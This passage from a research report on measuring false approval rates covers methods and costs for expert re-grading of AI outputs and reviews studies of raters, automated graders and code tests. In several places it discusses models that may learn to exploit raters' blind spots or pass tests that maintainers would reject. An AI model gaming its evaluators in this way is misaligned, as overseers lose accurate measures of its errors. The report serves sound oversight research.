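error rate = grader's rate on all outputs + (experts' rate − grader's rate, both on the subset)

Suppose the grader marks 7.0% of 20,000 outputs as wrong. On a random 2,000 of them, it marks 7.4% as wrong, while experts mark 10.1%. The grader therefore understates the error rate by 2.7 points, and adding this to 7.0% gives an estimated error rate of 9.7%. To find the false approval rate, the auditor would use the same method to estimate the share of outputs that are both wrong and approved, then divide that share by the error rate.

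If the experts are right, the estimated error rate is right on average, however bad the automated grader is. A good automated grader makes the estimate more precise, but only by a limited amount. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the automated grader's verdicts and the true ones. With an unlimited supply of automated verdicts, each expert grade gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) expert grades would without the automated grader. That is about 1.3 grades at a correlation of 0.5 and about 2 at a correlation of 0.7.

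They also proved that the factor cannot exceed 2 when the grader is no more accurate than the model it judges. An audit of a leading model could cut its 2,000 expert grades to 1,000 at best. In their experiments the savings were usually smaller, and exceeded a factor of 2 only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones.

This limit applies even to graders that agree closely with experts. Dorner and colleagues showed that a grader that agrees with the true verdict 95% of the time can still misstate an error rate by five percentage points in either direction. If the true rate is 10%, the reported rate could be 5%.

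The savings shrink further if the grader tends to miss the same errors as the raters. Suppose raters approved 60 of 100 wrong outputs and rejected the other 40, and the grader flags 36 of the rejected outputs but only 18 of the approved ones. An auditor who sent experts only the flagged outputs would confirm 54 errors, find that raters had approved 18 of them, and report a false approval rate of 33%, when the true rate is 60%.

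Prediction-powered inference avoids that mistake because experts also grade a random share of the outputs that the grader passed, but it barely reduces the number of expert grades needed. If this grader also flags 3% of right answers, its correlation with the experts on whether an answer is both wrong and approved is only about 0.3. Each expert grade then provides as much information as about 1.1 expert grades would without the grader, and the auditor still needs about 1,800 expert grades.

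Adding more graders helps less when they make the same errors. The nine language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Choosing graders from different companies may not help either, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found them about as correlated as graders from the same company.

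A grader can also help the auditor choose which outputs experts see. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on four collections of outputs that people had already judged. They recommend starting by sorting the outputs into groups by the grader's score, sampling each group in proportion to its size, and averaging the human verdicts. After that, the best further correction of the type they tested reduced the estimate's squared error by only 1% to 5%.

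Concentrating human effort on some groups sometimes gave larger gains, but it could backfire when the grader was confident about outputs on which people's verdicts still varied. Those outputs are the most likely to contain convincing errors, so an auditor looking for rater exploitation has good reason to keep to proportional sampling.

A correction for grading errors measured on one model's answers may not be accurate for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a language model that graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on one model's answers and 1.38 on the other's, where 1.00 would be no better than guessing. Applying a shared correction to both models produced a confident but wrong ranking.

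*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model grader tends to pass a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake, so its leniency depends on which model it is grading. Auditors who follow a product through several releases therefore have to pay for new expert grades each time.

### Testing whether training is the cause

An audit of the released model alone can show that raters approve 60% of its errors, but not that training on approval caused this. To test the cause, the auditor can use Wen and colleagues' comparison of shared errors. The "before" version would be a checkpoint (a copy of the model) saved just before that training began, run with the same tools and settings as the released model.

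Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% again takes about 385 errors, but here they must be errors that both versions make. If both versions fail on the same 5% of requests, the auditor needs 7,700 requests. Having experts grade both versions' answers to all of them would take 15,400 grades. The auditor can find the same shared errors with fewer grades by having experts grade the released model's answers first, and then the checkpoint's answers only where the released model was wrong. If the released model has a 10% error rate, that takes 7,700 grades plus 770, or 8,470 in all.

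Most of the requests should be opening messages. Later messages respond to what the released model wrote, so the checkpoint would be continuing another model's conversation.

A difference between the versions would still reflect every reward used in that training, so it could not be attributed to approval alone. To isolate the effect of approval, the developer would have to train another version without it, which no outside auditor can do.

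### A budget

Expert pay varies widely. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor states an average rate of $86 an hour, and that its postings range from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor offers $60 to $80 in its study of business professionals, and $50 to $175 in its *JSON-fluent & Rubrics Expert* posting for grading model outputs against a checklist. The estimates below use the $86 average.

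Grading times are harder to find. The business study allows experts about two hours to rank and score five outputs, or 24 minutes each, after they have spent 3 to 10 hours doing the same task themselves. Many chat answers are shorter than those outputs, but an auditor's experts would not have done the task first, so 24 minutes is a reasonable guess for a chat answer that needs checking. For long agent tasks, the best figure comes from GDPval, whose experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess work that would take a professional nearly seven hours.

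The budget also includes a second review of 540 outputs: the 270 that experts would mark wrong in the earlier example and 270 that they would pass. Raters receive the most that Wen and colleagues paid, which was $3 for a three-minute verdict and $9 for a ten-minute one. The last line adds the share kept by the company that recruits the experts. Sacra, an investment research site, puts contractors' pay at 60–70% of revenue at Mercor, one such company, so we divide the total by 0.65.

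| | 2,000 chat answers | 2,000 long agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grades | $68,800 | $312,500 |
| Second look at 540 outputs | $18,600 | $84,400 |
| Rater verdicts | $6,000 | $18,000 |
| Total pay | $93,400 | $414,900 |
| Total with recruiter's share | about $144,000 | about $638,000 |

At $150 an hour, the chat audit would cost about $244,000. Comparing two models with 3,850 outputs each would cost about $550,000 for chat answers and $2.5 million for agent tasks at the standard rate. Testing whether training is the cause would take 8,470 expert grades and cost roughly $600,000 for chat answers. These figures exclude the auditor's own staff, computing, and the legal and technical work of protecting users' privacy.

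The agent figure could easily be too low. GDPval's experts compared finished work products side by side, but an auditor often has only one output. To be sure that a financial model or a legal memo is right, an expert may have to redo the task. *APEX-Agents* (2026) used tasks modeled on work in banking, consulting and law. Experts who had not helped write the tasks completed 96 of them from scratch, averaging 1.37 hours each. Adding that time would bring the cost of the agent audit to about $1 million.

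Reviewing longer tasks would cost even more. GDPval's reviews took about 27% as long as the work. If that ratio held for a task that takes a professional 40 hours, each review would take about 11 hours and cost over $900 in pay.

These sums are large for a university group but small for the industry. Mercor says it pays its experts about $2 million a day in total, according to Fortune. At that rate, it spends as much in a little over an hour as the basic chat audit would spend on pay.

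### Questions with no agreed right answer

Experts often disagree even when neither has made a mistake. GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time about which piece of work was better. When other experts re-graded the cases in which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, about 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small study of AI-written analyses of lung cancer data, two experts' ratings of overall quality differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of AI system the study compared. A false approval rate calculated from such ratings would mean very little.

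Breaking an answer into parts can make it gradable. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI agents design software specifications, two people judged 28 responses against separate criteria, making 852 judgments each. They agreed on 89.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.74. An auditor can similarly check what career-change advice states about salaries or entry requirements, without judging whether the advice is wise. Ali and colleagues would rewrite the grading instructions whenever kappa falls below 0.6, and an audit could adopt the same rule. An answer can still mislead when every statement in it is true, for instance by leaving out the main risk, so the criteria also need to cover what a competent answer must include.

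Errors also differ in severity. In GDPval, graders most often labeled GPT-5's failures acceptable but weaker work, and they called roughly 3% of the failures catastrophic. An audit that counts a clumsy summary and a dangerous drug dose as one error each would hide the difference users care about most. Experts can record severity as they grade, and the auditor can publish a separate rate for serious errors, although estimating that rate requires a larger sample because serious errors are rarer.

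Experts will still disagree about some outputs. The auditor should keep these and show how much they could change the result. Suppose experts agree that 160 outputs are wrong, and raters approved 96 of them, a false approval rate of 60%. The experts can't agree on another 80, of which raters approved 70. Depending on which of the 80 are wrong, the false approval rate could be anywhere from 56% to 72%.

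### Finding people who can check the work

An auditor would need the same kinds of experts that AI companies are already hiring. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that AI firms' demand for data has increased sales at companies that contract with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade models' answers. This raises the price of an audit and threatens its independence. Someone who graded answers for a model's training may have taught it the mistake the audit is looking for, and would then mark that mistake correct. Mercor bars anyone who worked on a particular earlier project from its business study, because knowing that project's material would invalidate the results. An auditor would need a similar rule for anyone who has worked on the model under audit.

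Keeping the same experts from one audit to the next is difficult. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts judge models' answers to business decisions, notes that extending the test to newer models becomes less feasible as an organization loses access to the original graders. A new panel may be stricter than the old one, so the auditor can have it regrade a few hundred outputs from the previous round and compare the two sets of verdicts.

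For the most advanced work, there may be nobody who can give a reliable verdict in a reasonable time. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check their own models can be misled. Experts can be misled too. Where a decisive test exists, such as running a program or checking a formal proof by computer, it can replace the expert. Elsewhere, experts should be free to answer "can't tell", and the auditor should count those outputs with the disputed ones. A model that exploits its raters' blind spots would do so most easily on work that even experts struggle to check, so these outputs should be kept even though dropping them would make the audit cheaper and its result neater.

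## What expert re-grading of deployed systems has found

Experts have graded the answers of commercial AI products in several studies, but usually without a record of whether an ordinary user or rater had accepted them, so those studies measure only the error rate. In a smaller group of studies, reviewers re-judged outputs that a rater, a user or an automated test had already judged. These studies come closer to measuring the false approval rate, and two studies of computer code contain enough data to estimate it.

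### News questions

Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 chatbot answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

The organizers chose 30 questions from real searches, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. They preferred questions on which most of the broadcasters had published stories, regardless of difficulty. Each broadcaster added a request to use its reporting where possible. The questions resemble real use, but they are not a random sample of what people ask chatbots, and most users probably don't name a preferred broadcaster.

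The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and a problem of any size in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

The 45% covers more than false answers, because an answer with every fact right could still count as faulty if it cited a page that didn't support it, or no page at all. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, against 30–37% for the others, mostly because of sourcing. Yet the counts in the appendix show that Gemini did best on factual accuracy, with significant inaccuracies in about 14% of its answers, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. An auditor who has to sort answers into right and wrong would need to decide beforehand whether a bad citation makes an answer wrong.

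Staff at each broadcaster checked every significant problem that their journalists had reported, and a central team rechecked the data. This should have removed many false alarms. The EBU and BBC describe no similar check of the answers that journalists had passed, so errors the journalists missed would not have been caught. They also don't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. That figure would have been useful because the journalists were judging how AI companies handled the work of the journalists' own employers, who were pressing regulators to act at the time.

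The BBC had run an earlier round by itself, in which 51% of the assistants' answers had significant problems. In the BBC's part of the larger study, 37% did. The assistants may well have improved, but the questions had also changed. The organizers had to set the questions for the larger study further in advance, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures the following July, apparently because no newer round had appeared.

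The study can't provide a false approval rate because ordinary readers didn't judge its 2,709 answers. In a separate BBC survey, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The survey measured general trust, and some of those adults might have spotted a bad answer if shown one.

### Legal research

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested AI research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. Each tool searches a legal database and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The vendors had advertised this method as a way to avoid or nearly eliminate invented material.

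The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before running the test, so they could not choose questions based on the results. They copied 40 from a legal benchmark and a bar exam course, and wrote or adapted the other 162. Some tested for known weaknesses, including 22 that rested on a mistaken idea of the law. The questions cover the kind of work lawyers do, but they aren't a sample of what lawyers typed into these tools.

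An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool about 42%. Ask Practical Law AI answered only about 20% accurately, because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

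Length explains part of the difference. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, so each Westlaw answer had more chances to include a mistake. Any audit that gives one verdict per answer will penalize long answers in the same way.

Three people with legal expertise graded the answers, and a fourth re-graded 48 of them without seeing the earlier grades. The new grades matched the earlier ones on 85.4% of those answers, with a kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for work of this kind, though with only 48 answers the 85.4% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

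LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test and said "our promise is not perfection". It promised only that the linked citations were free of hallucination, which is a much narrower promise because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer or that a court has since overturned. In response to one test question, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. Thomson Reuters gave the team access to the Westlaw tool only after the first results came out.

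Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. If so, lawyers would approve them more often, which would show up in the false approval rate. The team did not test this, because it did not have lawyers judge the answers at their ordinary working speed.

### Prompts designed to draw out false claims

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes a recurring audit of whether chatbots repeat false claims spreading online. The company sells ratings of news sites and data on false claims, including to AI developers, so it stands to gain if chatbots look unreliable without that data.

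NewsGuard's testers write three kinds of prompt. An innocent prompt asks neutrally about a false claim, a leading prompt assumes the claim is true, and a "malign actor" prompt asks for help spreading it. In response to criticism of the leading and malign prompts, NewsGuard points out that some users do have an agenda and that propagandists do use chatbots.

That is a good reason to test such prompts, but the overall score depends on how many of each kind the testers include. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in response to 10% of innocent prompts, 20% of leading ones and 60% of malign ones. An even mix of the three gives a score of 30%. But if 95% of real users ask innocently, 4% ask leading questions and 1% want propaganda, the chatbot repeats false claims to about 11% of them.

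The malign prompts test whether a chatbot helps with misuse. A person who asks for propaganda and gets it has not been misled, so someone studying misleading answers would want to leave these prompts out.

According to the title of NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, which the EBU and BBC cite, the rate of false information had nearly doubled in a year. Some of NewsGuard's audits report only a combined score for all the chatbots, because the company says naming the worst would distract from an industry-wide problem. A combined score can't show which products got worse. The audits also can't provide a false approval rate, because no users judged the answers.

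### Answers that raters had marked flawless

OpenAI re-examined some of its own raters' approvals in 2024. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticize ChatGPT's code so that raters would notice more mistakes. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and then ranked criticisms of it, which taught CriticGPT to find similar bugs.

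The team then ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. Where the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the answers that a first contractor had called flawless.

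The 6% approximates the share of approved answers that are wrong, one of the two figures defined at the start. It is probably too low, because the second contractor likely shared many of the first's blind spots. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so it can't be applied to all the answers rated flawless, and the gap between 6% and 24% doesn't measure how much the critic helped. CriticGPT also sometimes invented bugs, and any that a contractor believed would have raised the 24%.

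More time would not necessarily have helped the raters catch what they missed. In the coding part of the study, contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. They still caught fewer of the planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT did when asked to criticize the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, but also to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

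Neither percentage gives the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approved, because calculating it also requires the number of wrong answers they rejected. Suppose raters mark 600 answers flawless, and 6% of those, or 36, are wrong. If the raters rejected another 100 wrong answers, they approved 36 of 136, or 26%. If they rejected only 20, they approved 36 of 56, or 64%. OpenAI had the ratings of the rejected answers and could have had some of those answers checked too.

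The team wrote that an ideal test would train one model with critics' help and one without, then compare the results, but that this was expensive. OpenAI's public summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra gives no later figures comparable to the 6% or the 24%.

### Second opinions on Chatbot Arena votes

People who vote on Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so the prompts are real, although many of them are hobbyists and researchers trying out models. Three teams have checked samples of votes from Chatbot Arena or similar sites.

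For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), graduate students at Berkeley re-judged 160 randomly chosen comparisons, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each comparison. For *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, PhD students did the re-judging. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two programmers with more than five years' experience ran the code from 470 randomly chosen conversations and had up to ten minutes for each.

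| | Users agreed with experts | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 73% and 78% | 90% |
| *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% |
| *VisionArena*, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| *BigCodeArena* | 80% and 86% | 83% |

Where the table has two figures, each is for a different expert. In most rows, users agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The exception is the comparison between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, in which users picked GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time and the experts picked it 87% and 89% of the time. The platform's researchers attributed the gap between users and experts mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The experts spent only a few minutes checking answers with a search engine, so they may have missed some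 of the same errors as the users.

Surge AI's result was far harsher. It disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it reviewed. One of those votes favored an answer with the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. (Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches.) But Surge AI sells data labeled by people it recruits, so it is in some sense Arena's competitor, and it doesn't explain how it chose the votes or who reviewed them.

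How a study counts ties could matter a lot. In *VisionArena*, agreement between users and experts drops from 72% to 56% when ties count as a possible verdict, and the experts agreed with each other only 59% of the time. Two people can evidently disagree about more than 40% of comparisons without either having missed an error.

All of these figures concern which answer was better, so they don't give a false approval rate. Chatbot Arena could provide one, because its voters can also mark both answers as bad. Experts could grade each answer as right or wrong, and researchers could then count how often voters didn't mark both as bad when both were wrong. None of the three teams reported this rate, which would be approximate because some voters will pick the less bad of two answers they don't believe.

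Arena voters also become more likely to choose "both are bad" over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and their share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair. Among the fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. In 2024, when most votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

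These voters may have been catching more errors or rejecting more good answers, and without expert grades nobody can tell which. Either way, if an auditor finds that users approved fewer wrong answers in one year than in the last, the users may have changed rather than the model. An auditor can guard against this by having each year's evaluators also judge some answers from an old, unchanged model. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this check by estimating voters' harshness each month from their votes on other unchanged models. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

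### Code that passed its tests

In software, the usual evaluator is a set of automated tests, which developers also use as a reward in training.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the original programmers' tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions, 4 that had passed the tests and 11 that had failed, and judged that none was ready to be added to the project without changes.

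The false approval rate depends heavily on what counts as wrong. The main function was missing or incorrect in all 11 solutions that failed the tests and in one of the 4 that passed. If only those 12 count as wrong, the false approval rate is 1 in 12, or 8%. If every solution that wasn't ready to merge counts as wrong, the rate is 4 in 15, or 27%. The additional faults were problems such as missing documentation and poor formatting, which the tests were not meant to catch. With only 15 solutions, both percentages are very rough.

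METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is much larger, and its reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark built from past problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 solutions written by five AI models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing where the solutions came from.

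METR did not calculate a false approval rate, but its counts allow an estimate. The five models each attempted 95 problems, and 265 of the 475 attempts, or 56%, passed the tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower, at about 21%. So 35% of all attempts passed the tests but would not have been merged, and another 44% failed the tests. If both groups count as wrong, 35 of every 79 wrong attempts passed the tests, a false approval rate of about 44%.

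That false approval rate is probably an overestimate, because the maintainers were strict. They approved only 68% of 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. Adjusting for this, METR put the gap between the tests' and the maintainers' approval rates at 24 percentage points instead of 35, which lowers the false approval rate to about 35%.

Other weaknesses could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The maintainers knew that the solutions had passed automated tests, so their verdicts were not fully independent of the tests they were checking, and they may have been more lenient. The estimate also treats every attempt that failed the tests as wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. This error is probably small,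 because when maintainers reviewed 31 failed attempts on 27 problems, they found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem.

As in the smaller study, many of the maintainers' objections were about code quality, not whether the code worked. If only code that doesn't work counted as a false approval, the rate would be lower than 35%, perhaps much lower. The models also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the code after a maintainer's comments.

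The gap between the share of solutions that passed the tests and the share that maintainers accepted widened by about 10 points a year as newer models came out. This could be because models were learning to satisfy tests and not maintainers, but the gap would also widen if maintainers kept accepting the same fraction of passing solutions while more solutions passed. The evidence for the trend is also weak. Its standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4 points a year with a standard error of 12.

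### The missing combination

None of these studies combines a random sample of a product's real outputs, ordinary evaluators' verdicts on them, and independent expert grades. The 35–44% range calculated above from METR's counts is for automated tests on old programming problems and can't be applied to people judging chatbot answers. No team compared a model before and after training on approval, so the studies can't show whether that training made errors harder to catch.

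Chatbot Arena is probably the cheapest place to start, because it already has people's own requests and their votes on the answers. Experts could grade one answer in each of 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons, and the other answer only where the first was wrong. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, and both answers are wrong in a tenth of the comparisons, this would take 2,400 grades and find about 200 such pairs. That is enough to estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, how often voters accept a wrong answer. At 24 minutes a grade and $86 an hour, the experts' pay would be about $83,000.

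The platform would have to supply the conversations, since the public log that Chen and colleagues used contains neither prompts nor answers. The result would also describe people who visit a website to compare models. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a medication sees only one answer and may be less inclined to doubt it.

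## What published rater-agreement and quality-check statistics could reveal

Anyone who pays for ratings needs a way to spot careless raters. One common check is to have several people rate the same answer and see whether they agree. Another is to mix in answers for which the developer already knows the correct rating. A developer that runs such checks could publish the results with almost no extra work and without releasing any conversations. But agreement measures only whether raters are consistent, and they can be very consistent while all missing the same errors.

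### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It tends to be high whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers:

| | Second rater approved | Second rater rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater approved | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First rater rejected | 5 | 5 | 10 |
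| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers. But two people who each approved 90% of answers at random, without reading them, would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If the two raters still agreed on 90 of the 100 answers but each rejected half, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. So as a model improves and raters reject fewer answers, kappa can fall even if they disagree no more often.

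Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the raters approve. For the table above, it comes to 0.88. A developer could report 90%, 0.44 or 0.88 for the same two raters, so it should publish the four counts and let readers calculate the statistics themselves.

### Why raters can agree and be wrong

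Now suppose 20 of the 100 answers are wrong. Both raters approve all 80 right answers and the same 14 wrong ones, and both reject the other 6. Percentage agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, yet the false approval rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

If only 6 of the answers had been wrong, two perfect raters would have produced the same verdicts, and the false approval rate would have been zero. Someone who has the verdicts but no reference grades can't tell these two cases apart.

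Raters who make different mistakes get lower agreement scores. If each rater still approves 70% of the wrong answers, but independently of the other, they will agree on about 92 of the 100 answers and kappa will drop to 0.26. This second pair is as accurate as the first and more useful, because in this example every answer they disagree on is wrong.

Statisticians can estimate raters' accuracy from their verdicts alone if they make an assumption about the raters' mistakes. The best-known method is the Dawid–Skene model, from 1979. It treats the correct verdict on each answer as unknown and gives each rater two rates: f, the chance of approving a wrong answer, and t, the chance of approving a right one. It then assumes independence: among wrong answers, one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely, and the same holds among right answers. If a share w of the answers is wrong, the chance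 that three raters all approve an answer is

w f₁f₂f₃ + (1 − w) t₁t₂t₃.

Each of the eight possible combinations of verdicts has a similar equation. Because the eight probabilities must add up to 1, only seven of the equations are independent, which is just enough to solve for the seven unknowns (w, three values of f and three of t). Two raters give only three independent equations for five unknowns. The method also requires assuming that raters do better than guessing, since otherwise a solution with right and wrong swapped would fit equally well.

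Suppose three raters never reject a right answer, and each independently accepts a wrong one with probability f. A wrong answer then gets exactly one rejection with probability 3f²(1 − f) and exactly two with probability 3f(1 − f)². Dividing the first by the second gives f / (1 − f), so we can estimate f from the number of answers with one rejection and the number with two, then use f to estimate how many wrong answers all three raters accepted.

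The calculation fails when raters share blind spots. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 100 of those are so convincing that all three raters approve them. Each rater independently approves 40% of the other 100, so the actual false approval rate is 140 out of 200, or 70%. About 29 answers will get one rejection and 43 will get two. From that ratio, the calculation would give a false approval rate (f) of 40% and a total of only 100 wrong answers. Hiring more raters of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would also approve the 100 convincing answers.

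There is good reason to expect people who rate AI outputs to share blind spots. Casper and colleagues note that raters' mistakes can be correlated. For instance, raters told to choose text that meets certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers. Raters who earn a fixed sum per item have a reason to save effort, and some knowledge workers now hand their work to chatbots. If several raters relied on the same chatbot, they would all miss the same problems. Hiring can have a similar effect. OpenAI's early process selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers' judgments, which screens out careless people but also favors people who overlook what the researchers overlook.

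### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to write normally, cautiously or assertively, or in simpler or more complex language. Crowdworkers then checked 1,500 outputs for factual mistakes and other faults. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

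| Style of answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Authors reported a factual error | Smallest possible share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In the normal style, crowdworkers reported errors in 4.3% of answers, while 20.3% contained one. They therefore missed at least 79% of the answers with errors, and more if some of their reports were false alarms. If a developer published the share of answers in which raters report an error and the share in which experts find one, outsiders could calculate the same minimum for its raters.

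The table is strong evidence that these crowdworkers missed most factual errors, but weaker evidence about the effect of tone. The authors checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The gap between crowdworkers and authors was about 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The authors also knew what they were testing. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false.

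The usual quality checks gave little warning of this. In an earlier experiment with a similar setup, crowdworkers passed an attention check more than 97% of the time, and their agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues call good. But the attention check was easy, because workers passed by rating an answer written for a completely different request lower than a normal answer.

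Time pressure probably contributed. Crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Even raters who spot an error may give it too little weight. In the earlier experiment, separate crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality, and factual errors lowered those ratings much less than refusals to answer did. In the later experiment, more assertive answers tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Training on such ratings could therefore reward a model more for sounding confident than for being accurate.

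Consistent with this, Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call the evidence preliminary, and the two models differ in many other ways. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere.

### What developers disclose

Developers used to publish some agreement figures. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that its training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a paper from the same year on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. Both figures measure how often people agreed on which of two answers was better, and random choices would agree about half the time.

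Recent documents from the same companies are less informative. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), the GPT-6 Astra summary and the Claude Opus 5 system card include no figures on how well raters agree or how often they are right. The EU form that the GPT-5.2 summary follows has no question about either. Other developers, or other documents from these two companies, may still report such figures.

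Casper and colleagues proposed a fuller set of disclosures in 2023. For human feedback, a developer would describe:

- the data used in the model's original training, which can introduce biases before any rater is involved
- how it selected and trained its raters
- how it chose the examples they judged, and how it guarded against people submitting malicious ones
- what kind of feedback they gave, such as choices between two answers or numerical scores
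- what it did to check the quality of the feedback and the consistency between raters

It would also explain how its reward model handles disagreement between raters, publish that model's test results, and report whether the finished model can deceive a person. Casper and colleagues suggest disclosing information privately to auditors when publishing it could help others build dangerous systems.

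The item on quality checks comes closest to what an outsider needs, but a developer could satisfy it by reporting only rater agreement. It would be more useful if it also covered how often raters were right.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, covers raters' reliability even less. Three of its 100 yes-or-no indicators concern the people who produce training data. One covers which organizations supply the data, another what instructions the workers get, and the third their pay, location and protections. None covers whether raters agree or are accurate. A separate indicator, on feedback, concerns complaints and comments from users.

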